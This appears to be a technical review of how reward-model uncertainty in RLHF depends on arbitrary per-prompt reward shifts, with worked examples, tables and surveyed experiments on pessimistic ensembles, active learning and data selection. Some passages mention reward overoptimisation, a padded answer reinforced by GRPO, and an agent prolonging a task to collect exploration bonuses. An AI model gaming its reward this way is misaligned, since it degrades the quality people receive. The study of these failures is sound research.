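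Instead of lowering the reward, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, make it costlier for a policy to move towards uncertain responses. They multiply each response's term in the Kullback-Leibler divergence by σ²(x, y), the variance of its reward. They state that the best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / (βσ²(x, y))),

and compare the ratio of reward to variance to the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return by its risk.

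That ratio depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and a variance of 2, while B has a reward of 1 and a variance of 0.5. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the exponents are 1 and 2, so the formula gives B a probability of 0.73. If we subtract 10 from both rewards, the exponents become −4 and −18, and A's probability rises above 0.9999. When rewards are negative, a larger variance brings the ratio closer to zero, so greater uncertainty makes the formula favour a response.

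The objective doesn't have this defect. Adding a constant to the rewards raises every policy's expected reward equally and leaves the weighted divergence unchanged, so the best policy can't change. The stated formula is wrong because it doesn't fully account for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Imposing this with a Lagrange multiplier m gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − m) / (βσ²(x, y)) − 1).

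When the variances differ, m affects each response differently, so it doesn't drop out as a common factor. Adding a constant to the rewards raises m by the same amount, and the two changes cancel. In the example, A gets 0.41 and B gets 0.59 whatever constant is added.

In their experiments, Banerjee and Gopalan used a different formula from the faulty one. They subtracted βσ(x, y) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) from the reward, where σ is the standard deviation across ten reward heads. The common constant is harmless here, but disagreement about the level raises σ for every response to a prompt, which strengthens the penalty on that prompt even if the heads agree about every gap.

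Other training methods remove the level from the reward but can bring it back through the error bar. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a constant added to all the rewards cancels. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps this procedure but gives less weight to responses whose rewards have wide prediction intervals. The paper illustrates the need for this with a group of four responses with an average reward of 9. A padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and a good, concise one scores 8, so plain GRPO reinforces the padded answer with a weight of 1.66 and discourages the good one with a weight of −0.15.

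They train the reward model to predict numerical rewards, so adding a constant to its predictions would change the loss. Their intervals therefore don't have a free shift. If a developer instead took the interval widths from an uncentred ensemble trained on comparisons, large differences in the members' overall reward levels could make every response to a prompt look unreliable.

### Choosing which comparisons to buy

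Labels are expensive, so developers try to collect the most informative ones, a practice called active learning. A rule that requests comparisons where individual rewards have the highest variance can use the whole labeling budget on a shift in the rewards that no comparison reveals.

In this example, the rewards for all responses to two prompts have independent normal priors with variance 1, and the labels are evenly split. The first prompt has two responses, which labellers have compared 10,000 times. The second has ten responses, and labellers have compared each of the 45 pairs once.

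| | Prompt with two responses | Prompt with ten responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons so far | 10,000 | 45 |
| Variance of each reward | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Variance of the gap between two responses | 0.0004 | 0.57 |
| Mutual information between the next label and the rewards | 0.00005 | About 0.06 |

A rule based on the variance of single rewards assigns the 10,001st comparison, and every later one, to the first prompt, because the variance there never falls below 0.5. A rule based on the variance of gaps, or on the information in the next label, assigns the 10,001st comparison to the second prompt, where a label is about a thousand times as informative.

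A rule that concerns labels can still lead to a wrong decision if it computes its uncertainty from single rewards. *RewardUQ* takes its bounds on preference probabilities from *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2025), which selects training data by uncertainty. Each bound pairs the high extreme of one reward with the low extreme of the other. At one standard deviation, the bounds are 0.20 and 0.80 for the first prompt and 0.23 and 0.77 for the second. A developer who chose the wider interval under these priors would again pick the first prompt, which has 10,000 comparisons.

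*RewardUQ* also lists methods that use the reward margin, the estimated gap between two responses' rewards, such as the one in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), by Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues. The shift cancels out of the margin, so these methods can't try to estimate it. But a small margin alone doesn't distinguish a pair that labellers have hardly compared from one on which they are known to split evenly. Both prompts in the table have an estimated gap of zero, so a rule that used only the margin would give them equal priority.

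Exploration bonuses add uncertainty to the score instead of subtracting it, so that a policy tries responses or actions whose rewards are uncertain. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022), cited in *RewardUQ*, takes this approach with a reward ensemble. Like pessimism, a bonus based on single rewards depends on the normalisation. In the example with a mean gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, adding one standard deviation selects B if A's reward is set to zero and A if B's reward is set to zero.

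In tasks with many steps, a bonus can also affect how long the agent continues. Comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine whether a constant is added to the reward at every step, so ensemble members can disagree about that constant. Their disagreement produces a positive bonus at every step, and an agent that can prolong the task collects it more often.

*RewardUQ* doesn't test how well any of these rules work. It leaves policy training and active learning out of its comparison, on the grounds that their results would reflect other influences as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

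### How pessimistic ensembles have performed

Coste and colleagues made an early case for pessimism. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for people, and trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preferences. The members of each ensemble differed in the random initialization of their output layer and in the order of the training data. In some runs, they flipped 25 per cent of the labels to simulate disagreement among people.

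In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles improved on single reward models, raising the final score from the large model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by 70 to 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging eventually selected worse responses as n grew, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. The three methods still had similar final results. With reward models of 44 million parameters and noisy labels, responses chosen by the average beat those chosen by single models 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.3 per cent for the minimum and 58.2 per cent for the variance penalty.

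Pessimism helped more in policy training. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, policies trained on the average won 56 per cent of comparisons against policies trained on single reward models, and those trained with the variance penalty won 63 per cent. Neither pessimistic rule fully prevented overoptimisation, in which the learned reward rises while quality falls, unless the researchers added a small Kullback-Leibler penalty.

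The variance penalty did respond to something other than a fixed shift in reward. With noisy labels, the variance across ensemble members grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when a policy maximised the average reward, but rose by only about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Shifts that apply equally to all responses to a prompt contribute the same variance throughout training, so the growth must involve disagreement about the reward gaps between responses, perhaps combined with the covariance between that disagreement and the shifts.

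Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from pessimism. The table gives their best-of-n results for ensembles of five models with 3 billion parameters each, pretrained with different random seeds. Each figure shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the original policy.

| How the developer combines the scores | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
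| --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Most of the gain came from using an ensemble instead of a single reward model, and the mean, which a shift can't distort, did best. With the smallest reward models, the pessimistic rules were slightly ahead on summaries, at about 73 per cent against 72 for the mean, but the mean did much better in policy training for dialogue. Under a weak Kullback-Leibler penalty, policies trained on the mean had an average score of 1.22 from the larger reward model, compared with 0.64 for policies trained on the mean minus one standard deviation and −0.35 for those trained on a single reward model.

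Researchers also disagree about whether to use the minimum of an ensemble's reward estimates. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trains a shared language model with a separate linear layer for each ensemble member. It favours the minimum over the mean and a lower confidence bound because the minimum is simpler and better suited to minimising epistemic uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall.

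In Banerjee and Gopalan's experiment, a variance-weighted penalty made policies more consistent but lowered their average score by enough to outweigh that benefit. They started from GPT-2, a small language model, and trained 40 cautious policies with this penalty and 40 with an ordinary one, matching the two sets for distance from GPT-2. On a separate reward model, GPT-2 scored 0.19 on average, the cautious policies 0.22 and the ordinary ones 0.34. The variance between policies was 0.012 for the cautious set and 0.06 for the ordinary set. If the scores were roughly normal, about 39 per cent of cautious policies would fall below GPT-2's average, compared with about 27 per cent of ordinary ones. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's theoretical claim that cautious policies are less likely than ordinary ones to do worse than the starting policy.

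None of these experiments isolates the effect of the prompt shift. Coste and colleagues do not describe centring the members' scores. Their gains show that pessimism can work with whatever shift was present, but not whether it would have worked better without one. Eisenstein and colleagues centred all their reward models trained on comparisons, so the small differences between their rules are weak evidence about uncentred ensembles. Banerjee and Gopalan measured the variance of gaps separately but trained their cautious policies with the spread of single rewards. To isolate the effect, a researcher could take one ensemble, add different constants to its members' scores for each prompt, and count how often each rule changes its choice.

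## How can uncertainty be measured so that the shift drops out?

A developer who has every ensemble member's scores can remove the shift by subtracting scores within each member before measuring the spread across members, as with the standard deviation of the gap between two scores. The same order works for many other quantities, and a rule about weights identifies them.

### Weights that sum to zero

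The zero-sum rule for the rewards of one prompt extends to weighted sums over many prompts, Σ w(x, y) r(x, y). If comparisons determine every difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, such a sum is identified if and only if its weights sum to zero within each prompt.

To prove this, pick any response y₀ to each prompt and write every other reward as the reward of y₀ plus a gap:

Σ w(x, y) r(x, y) = Σₓ r(x, y₀) [Σ_y w(x, y)] + Σ w(x, y) [r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)].

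If the weights for each prompt sum to zero, the first term on the right vanishes and only gaps remain. If the weights for some prompt sum to W ≠ 0, adding C to all the rewards for that prompt changes the total by CW without changing any predicted comparison. The total can then be any number without affecting how well the rewards fit the data.

| Quantity | Sum of the weights within each prompt | Identified? |
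| --- | --- | --- |
| A's reward | 1 | No |
| The gap between A and B | 0 | Yes |
| A's reward minus the average of A, B and C | 0 | Yes |
| A's reward minus the reward of an answer about train times | 1 for one prompt, −1 for the other | No |
| A policy's expected reward | The prompt's share of all prompts | No |
| A policy's expected reward minus a reference policy's on the same prompts | 0 | Yes |

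The weights must sum to zero within each prompt. The shift doesn't drop out of A's lead over the train answer, because the two answers belong to different prompts, even though their weights sum to zero overall. The tilted shirt policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Its expected reward is 1.58 if the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and 11.58 if they are 12, 11 and 10, but its lead over the uniform reference policy is 0.58 in both cases.

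The shift therefore doesn't affect an ensemble's variance for such a quantity or for any function of the gaps, such as the probability that labellers prefer A to B.

If the comparison graph for a prompt has separate pieces and each response has its own reward, the weights must meet the stricter condition of summing to zero within each piece.

### Pessimism relative to a reference

Several theoretical papers build a subtraction into pessimism itself. Zhu and colleagues do so for linear rewards, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). They fit θ by maximum likelihood and call the result θ̂. They then form a confidence set of all θ for which

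(θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f².

Here Σ is the matrix of feature differences between compared responses, λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible, and f sets the size of the set. Let φ_π be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives across prompts. The algorithm scores π by the lowest value of θᵀ(φ_π − v) over the set, where v is a reference vector that the developer chooses. This works out as

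θ̂ᵀ(φ_π − v) − f √((φ_π − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)),

and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest score.

Their guarantee limits how far the expected reward of the chosen policy can fall short of the best policy's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

K √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²) · √((φ* − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ* − v)).

K is a universal constant, d the number of features, n the number of comparisons, B a bound on the length of θ, and φ* the average feature vector of the best policy. The first square root measures how precisely the comparisons determine θ in the directions they cover. It grows with the number of features and the confidence required (a smaller δ), and shrinks with more comparisons. The term λB² appears because λ is added to the matrix.

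The factor γ is meant to be the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps, which equals the information in the most lopsided possible comparison. The paper sets γ = 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors. But a gap can be as large as 2LB, and the paper's theorem for rankings split into pairs uses 2LB. With LB = 2, γ is 0.105 under the paper's formula and 0.018 if 2LB replaces LB, so the corrected bound could be about six times as large.

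The second square root measures coverage and is the only place where v appears. This coverage factor is small if the comparisons varied the features in which the best policy differs from v. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0), as A and B would have if the features were a constant and a warning about hot water. Comparing A with B gives no information about the constant's weight. If v is zero and A is the better response, the coverage factor is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and about 100 for λ = 0.0001. After multiplication by the first factor, the whole bound stays above KB however many comparisons labellers make. If v is B's feature vector, the constant cancels, the coverage factor never exceeds 1, and the bound can shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

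The paper also gives a reason to use pessimism. It constructs a problem with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) extend the idea beyond linear rewards. Their confidence set contains every reward function whose log-likelihood is close enough to the highest. For each policy, they calculate its expected reward minus that of a reference distribution of trajectories, using the reward function in the set that makes this difference lowest. They then choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. They explain that the reference is necessary because the set "cannot measure the uncertainty of the reward of a single trajectory".

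Let e(y) be the error that a candidate reward function makes on response y. Coverage is measured with a ratio. Its numerator is the average of e under the target policy minus its average under the reference, and its denominator is the root mean square of e(y) − e(y') over the kinds of pairs that labellers compared. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio over all candidate reward functions, or zero if every ratio is negative. Adding a constant to a candidate's rewards changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, because both contain only differences in e.

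The guarantee can still be very weak for long responses. If the reference is the distribution that produced one side of the compared pairs, the coefficient is at most the square root of a probability ratio. This is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the distribution that produced the other side. A policy that doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens raises this ratio to about a million, so the bound on the coefficient is about 1,000. Zhan and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the guarantee must depend to some extent on how well the data cover whole trajectories.

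They also let labellers compare trajectories that start in different states, which leaves only one constant free. When labellers compare responses only within a prompt, each prompt has its own free constant, and these constants cancel only if the reference distribution contains the same prompts in the same proportions as the policy's.

### How the choice of reference affects the policy

Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting v doesn't change the induced policy. This is true for any fixed reward function, because θᵀv is the same for every policy. But their pessimistic algorithm minimises over θ, and θᵀv varies with θ, so subtracting v can change which θ is least favourable for each policy, and therefore which policy the algorithm chooses.

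In the earlier example, B's estimated lead over A is 1 with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose the confidence set contains every lead from −1 to 3. The reference can be A, B, or a policy that gives each response half the time.

| Reference | Worst-case score of A | Worst-case score of B | Worst-case score of the even mixture | Chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | A |
| B | −3 | 0 | −1.5 | B |
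| Even mixture | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Even mixture |

The scores of A and B match their scores under the three normalisations with a penalty of one standard deviation. Satisfying the zero-sum rule therefore hasn't made the choice unique, but its dependence on the reference can now be interpreted. The reference always scores zero, so another policy can replace it only if no reward function in the set rates that policy lower than the reference. In this example, the evidence is too weak to justify a change from any of the three references.

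For the same reason, Zhan and colleagues can guarantee that, with high probability, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference, even if the data cover nothing else well. They recommend using one of the distributions that generated the compared trajectories as the reference. A developer replacing a deployed model could use that model, since the developer needs to know whether the new policy improves on it.

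### References averaged over prompts

A reference that looks right can still break the rule. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) adds the Kullback-Leibler penalty to the problem and offers two kinds of pessimism. Both measure uncertainty relative to a vector ν, typically the average feature vector of a reference policy over all prompts. Option I averages the trained policy's features over prompts, subtracts ν and computes a single uncertainty for the whole policy. Option II computes an uncertainty for each response from φ(x, y) − ν and subtracts a multiple of it from that response's reward.

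The weights in Option I sum to zero within each prompt because both averages contain the same prompts. Option II subtracts an average over all prompts from a response to just one of them, so its weights don't sum to zero within each prompt.

Suppose half of the prompts are about laundry, and the reward model has a feature that equals 1 for those prompts and 0 for the rest. The feature never differs within a compared pair, so comparisons can't determine its weight. In Option I it cancels. In Option II, the feature's entry in φ(x, y) − ν is 0.5 or −0.5, which with λ = 0.01 adds 0.25/0.01 = 25 to the squared uncertainty of every response. As with an independent shift under a standard-deviation penalty, this removes most of the difference between responses' uncertainties.

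Xiong and colleagues prefer Option I in theory, since it gives a tighter bound and ensures the policy is no worse than the reference. The bound is tighter because errors can cancel across prompts. If a policy adds a warning on half the prompts and drops one on the other half, uncertainty about the value of warnings has no effect on its average reward. But Option II is easier to use, because a developer can pass the lowered rewards to a standard training algorithm.

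Option II would satisfy the rule if it subtracted the reference policy's average features for the same prompt, φ(x, π_ref), instead of ν. The argument behind the guarantee would still work, because subtracting the reference's reward on each prompt changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. When Xiong and colleagues collect new comparisons, they similarly choose a second policy whose features differ from the first policy's, prompt by prompt, in directions that earlier comparisons cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues also suggest asking labellers about the pair whose feature difference is the most uncertain.

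### When numerical ratings are available

If the data contain information about the level, subtraction discards it. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) examines this for datasets in which each response has a numerical rating. It assumes that the true reward is f(x, y) + b(x), where f can be learned by a reward model and b is an arbitrary prompt shift. Value regression fits the ratings themselves, while value difference regression fits the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt. Both methods use squared error.

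They judge both methods by the centred reward, which is a response's reward minus the average reward of the responses that a reference policy gives to the same prompt:

r(x, y) − E[r(x, Y)], where Y is drawn from π_ref(· | x).

An accuracy measure based on the centred reward ignores the prompt shift.

For a finite set of M candidate reward functions, Lee and colleagues prove these bounds on the mean squared error of the centred reward, here without numerical constants:

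- ratings: ε + ((F² + FR)/N_x + σ²/N) log(M/δ)
- differences: (F²/N_x + (σ² + FR)/N) log(M/δ)

N_x is the number of prompts, N the total number of ratings, σ² a bound on the noise variance, F the largest absolute reward any candidate can give, and R a bound on the ratings. ε is the mean squared error of the best candidate. It can be large just because no candidate can reproduce b(x), even if one of them gets every gap within a prompt right. If easy questions tend to get both high ratings and long answers, a model fitted to the ratings could assign higher rewards to longer answers because the questions were easy. Fitting differences within a prompt removes that influence and also divides the FR term by the number of responses per prompt.

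Taking differences can discard information about the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is linear, with a single weight multiplying a single feature that is 1 for most responses and 2 for a rare kind. Every rating carries information about the weight, but a difference does so only if exactly one of the two responses is of the rare kind. If that kind makes up 1 per cent of responses, this happens in about 2 per cent of pairs. Lee and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Differences remove the bias due to b(x), but they can have a higher variance when responses to the same prompt rarely differ in the features that matter.

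A simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each showed both effects. Without a prompt shift, fitting the ratings led to better choices than fitting differences in every tested setting that included the rarer kind of response. When the rarer kind made up 2 per cent of responses, fitting differences led to better choices once the shift was large enough.

The researchers also trained linear scorers on a language model's internal representations, using 800 prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With at least 64 rated responses per prompt, fitting differences lowered the average loss on new prompts for all three reward models. With 512, it lowered the loss by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 per cent. Few human datasets have that many ratings per prompt.

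These results don't apply directly to Bradley-Terry training, because Lee and colleagues leave the logistic loss for future work and a dataset of comparisons has no ratings to fit. But Bradley-Terry training has a similar variance problem. If pairs rarely differ in an important feature, that feature's effect on the gaps remains uncertain.

### Which error bar answers which question?

Suppose labellers have compared A with B about 100 times, B with C about 25 times and A with C about 40 times. If each reward gap were estimated only from its own comparisons, the variances would be roughly 0.05, 0.20 and 0.25, respectively. Combining all the comparisons gives a standard deviation of 0.21 for the gap between A and B, and 0.35 for each of the other two gaps.

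The table shows the error bars for A, B and C under different conventions. Its last two columns give the standard deviation a reader would infer for a gap by treating the two error bars as independent.

| Error bar relative to | A | B | C | Inferred for A minus B (correct: 0.21) | Inferred for A minus C (correct: 0.35) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response B | 0.21 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
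| Response C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| The average of the three | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| The average under the tilted policy | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Nothing (quasi-variances) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

A reference response is useful when a developer has a default answer, such as a standard refusal, and wants to know whether another response is better. Each error bar then includes the uncertainty about the default, so if labellers have rarely compared the default with other responses, every other response will have a wide error bar.

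Subtracting the average reward over a policy's samples shows how a response compares with what the policy usually produces. A's error bar is only 0.07 under the tilted policy because that policy mostly produces A. The developer should use the same samples for every ensemble member so that the constants cancel exactly, however few samples there are.

A sum-to-zero penalty during training has a similar purpose, but it uses the compared responses instead of the policy's samples. Subtracting an average after scoring is more dependable because it cancels each prompt's constant, even on new prompts. Zhu and colleagues use a still weaker constraint to make θ identifiable, requiring its entries to sum to zero. This removes the free constant when there is one prompt and each response has its own feature, but a single equation can't remove a separate constant for every prompt.

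Quasi-variances address a different need: printing one error bar per response from which readers can work out the uncertainty of any gap. Statisticians use them for this purpose, and Firth and de Menezes set out their theory in 2004. The aim is to find numbers q such that, for every pair,

q(y) + q(y') ≈ Var(r(x, y) − r(x, y')).

Three responses have three gaps and three unknown variances, one per response, so an exact solution exists. The variance for A is ½[Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)] = 0.025, and its square root is the 0.16 in the table. Four responses have six gaps but four unknowns, so the fit is usually approximate. The calculation uses only the variances of gaps, so the shift has no effect.

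Quasi-variances can fail for reward ensembles. If two members score A, B and C at (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), the variances of the A–B, B–C and A–C gaps are 2, 2 and 8. The exact solution then gives B a quasi-variance of −2, which no error bar can represent.

A developer can answer all of these questions with the full covariance matrix of the rewards, or by keeping every ensemble member's scores. For 20 members and 64 responses to a prompt, that is 1,280 scores. From them, the developer can compute the spread of the gap between any two rewards, or count how many members rank the selected response first.

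### A check with random constants

A developer can test whether an existing uncertainty score depends on the shift without retraining anything. For each ensemble member and each prompt, the developer draws a random number, adds it to that member's rewards for all responses to that prompt, and then recomputes the score. The altered members predict every comparison within a prompt exactly as before, so any change in the score must come from the change in reward level.

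The constants must differ between members, because adding 10 to every member's rewards would leave the standard deviation of a single reward across members unchanged, and a faulty score would pass. They must also differ between prompts, or a score that compares a response with an average over all prompts could pass. Rules that depend on an order, such as taking the lowest score, may pass one draw by chance, so it helps to use large constants and repeat the draw.

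The two members scored A, B and C at (1, 0, −1) and (1, 2, 3). Adding 4 to the first member's rewards and −6 to the second's raises the standard deviation of A's reward from 0 to 7.07, but the standard deviation of the gap between A and B stays at 1.41.

| Score | Effect of the random constants |
| --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of one response's reward | Changes |
| Lowest reward that any member gives a response | Changes |
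| Bounds on a preference probability built from two single-reward intervals | Change |
| Standard deviation of a gap | None |
| Standard deviation of a response's lead over the policy's average for the same prompt | None |
| Spread of the members' predicted preference probabilities | None |

The shift also changes the average reward across ensemble members, but it doesn't change which response best-of-n selects using that average, so the developer should check the decision as well as the score.

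An algorithm can use one uncertainty measure that removes the shift and another that doesn't. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of reward models and uses their disagreement twice. To choose which trajectories to show to labellers, it looks for pairs on which the members' predicted preference probabilities differ most, and the shift drops out of this measure. When it trains the final policy, it subtracts a multiple of the largest difference between two members' rewards for the same state and action, and this penalty still includes the shift. For the members with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 12, 11, 10, the first measure is 0 for every pair and the second is 10 for every response.

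Their experiments support using pairwise disagreement to choose comparisons. In a grid-world task, choosing recorded pairs at random required an average of 105 comparisons to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale of 100. Choosing the recorded pairs with the most disagreement required 66. Simulating new trajectories from plausible best policies, and again choosing by disagreement, required 49. The experiments didn't test whether a different penalty would have improved the final policies.

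A Bayesian linear head has no ensemble members, but a developer can draw several weight vectors from its posterior and treat each as a member. Option II of Xiong and colleagues then fails the check, and Option I passes if both averages are taken over the same prompts.

An uncertainty score that stays the same when constants are added to the rewards may still be a poor measure, since any score that ignores the rewards has this property. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) penalise responses whose internal representations lie far from those of the supervised model's responses, and they argue that this amounts to pessimism. Adding constants to the rewards doesn't change this distance, but the distance may not track uncertainty about the reward gaps between responses. To check whether it does, a developer needs fresh comparisons to test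 whether the predicted preferences are less accurate where the score is high.

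## When does the shift itself matter, and what data would fix it?

Subtracting scores within a prompt is safe when the developer is choosing the best response to that prompt. When a decision compares rewards across prompts, subtraction can discard information the developer needs, but keeping the raw scores means relying on levels that the comparisons never determined.

### Decisions that compare rewards across prompts

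The shirt responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the two train answers have rewards of 5 and 3. As before, we can add 10 to the shirt rewards without changing any predicted comparison. In the last row of the table, a developer tests model P on the shirt question, where it gives response A, and model Q on the train question, where it gives the worse answer.

| Decision | Shirt rewards of 2, 1, 0 | Shirt rewards of 12, 11, 10 |
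| --- | --- | --- |
| Show the best answer to each question | A and the better train answer | A and the better train answer |
| Reject every answer that scores below 4 | Only the better train answer passes | All three shirt answers and the better train answer pass |
| Keep the two highest-scoring answers as training data | Both train answers | A and B |
| Compare the average scores of P and Q | Q leads by 1 | P leads by 9 |

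If the developer tested both models on both questions, the shift would raise both averages equally and cancel out in the comparison. It matters when the test sets differ, for example when a developer compares this month's average score with last month's and users have started asking different questions.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked for such effects in existing reward models. They used HelpSteer, a dataset of responses that people rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and its successor HelpSteer2. They set score thresholds that kept 30 per cent of responses on one half of their HelpSteer prompts. The same thresholds kept 26 to 35 per cent on the other half, and 46 to 60 per cent on HelpSteer2 for five of six models. Some of the increase on HelpSteer2 could reflect better responses, so the result shows that a fixed threshold is unreliable but not that the shift alone is the cause.

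Prompt length is a cleaner example. All 17 reward models and automated judges in this test scored responses to the longer half of HelpSteer2's single-turn prompts lower on average than responses to the shorter half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. People rated responses to the two halves almost the same. A model tested mostly on long prompts would therefore look worse than one tested on short prompts, even if people found the two models equally helpful.

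### Subtracting a prompt's mean or a batch's mean

Policy training also mixes prompts, but the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so training doesn't need each prompt's reward level. When GRPO subtracts each prompt's average reward, the shirt rewards become 1, 0 and −1 and the train rewards become 1 and −1, whatever the shift.

A developer could instead subtract the average over a batch that contains several prompts. If the five answers are in one batch, their average is 2.2 before the shift and 8.2 after it.

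| Answer | Minus the batch average, before the shift | Minus the batch average, after the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| B | −1.2 | 2.8 |
| C | −2.2 | 1.8 |
| Better train answer | 2.8 | −3.2 |
| Worse train answer | 0.8 | −5.2 |

Before the shift, a policy-gradient update makes all three shirt answers less likely and both train answers more likely. After the shift, the update does the opposite. Over many samples, the effect of a prompt's level averages to almost zero, as it does without normalisation, so the main drawback is noisier updates.

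Dividing by the batch's standard deviation has a more lasting effect. The shift raises that standard deviation from 1.72 to 3.54, so the normalised gap between A and B falls from 0.58 to 0.28. If the developer normalises the reward but not the Kullback-Leibler penalty, the smaller gap has about the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight, so the trained policy stays closer to the reference policy.

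### What Poolwise measured

Selecting training data is different, because a developer who wants the best 30 per cent of a large pool has to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed the Poolwise protocol for this decision. Poolwise ranks all the responses in a pool by reward, keeps a fixed fraction and calculates the average quality of the responses it keeps, using labels that don't come from the reward model. It reports accuracy within prompts separately.

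The main test used 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each, and kept 30 per cent of the responses, or 454. Random selection would give an average helpfulness of 2.83, and selection by the human ratings would give 3.73. Six open reward models selected sets with averages of 3.20 to 3.33.

The researchers then removed each prompt's level. They had two small language models write twelve new reference responses to every prompt, and subtracted the average reward of these references from the rewards of the four rated responses. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected set for all six models.

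| Reward model | Training data | Change in average helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | −0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | −0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | −0.148 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | −0.066 |

For the first model, subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced. Because only half of the selections changed, the overall loss was half of that difference, or 0.33, which is about three-quarters of the model's original advantage over random selection.

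The models trained on comparisons generally lost the most, so their levels must have contained useful information even though training never determined them. One likely source is the features shared by responses to different prompts. If a model learns from comparisons that complete answers beat incomplete ones, it will also give higher rewards to a prompt whose answers are all complete. This generalization comes from the form of the network rather than from any comparison between prompts, so it can help on one dataset and mislead on another, as it may have done with long prompts.

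The experiment also removed more than an arbitrary constant, because the average reward of the references depends partly on how well the two small models answered the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that no set of references isolates a pure prompt effect. References from a third language model produced smaller losses.

To describe how much the level matters in a set of scores, they estimate the between-prompt variance share, the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. It is near 0 if every prompt has the same average and 1 if all responses to a prompt have the same score. (The estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.)

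| Dataset | Human helpfulness ratings | Reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 models and judges) |
| HelpSteer2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (the six models above) |

Reward models vary more between prompts than people's ratings do. Noise in the ratings explains some of the difference on HelpSteer, where correcting for it would raise the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55. It can't explain the difference on HelpSteer2, where the human share is close to zero even after the correction.

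A reward model can have a high share and still be good at selection. Prompt shifts can give the share any value from 0 up to almost 1, and how well the model selects depends on whether the levels match real differences in quality. They partly matched on HelpSteer, where the six models' average scores for a prompt correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 with people's average ratings of other responses to the same prompt. The corresponding correlation between two sets of human ratings was 0.38.

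Better selection may not produce a better language model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model on data selected with raw rewards and another on data selected after subtraction, and detected no difference between them. Both copies won only 50 to 51 per cent of comparisons with the original model, so the test had little chance of revealing a difference.

### When the environment changes

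A developer may also train a reward model in one setting and use it in another. Skalse and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.2 that this can fail badly when the reward depends on the next state. Suppose the available data determine only the expected reward of each action in the training environment, and the probabilities of the next states then change. For any action whose probabilities changed, and any value, some reward function fits the training data perfectly but gives the action that expected reward in the new environment.

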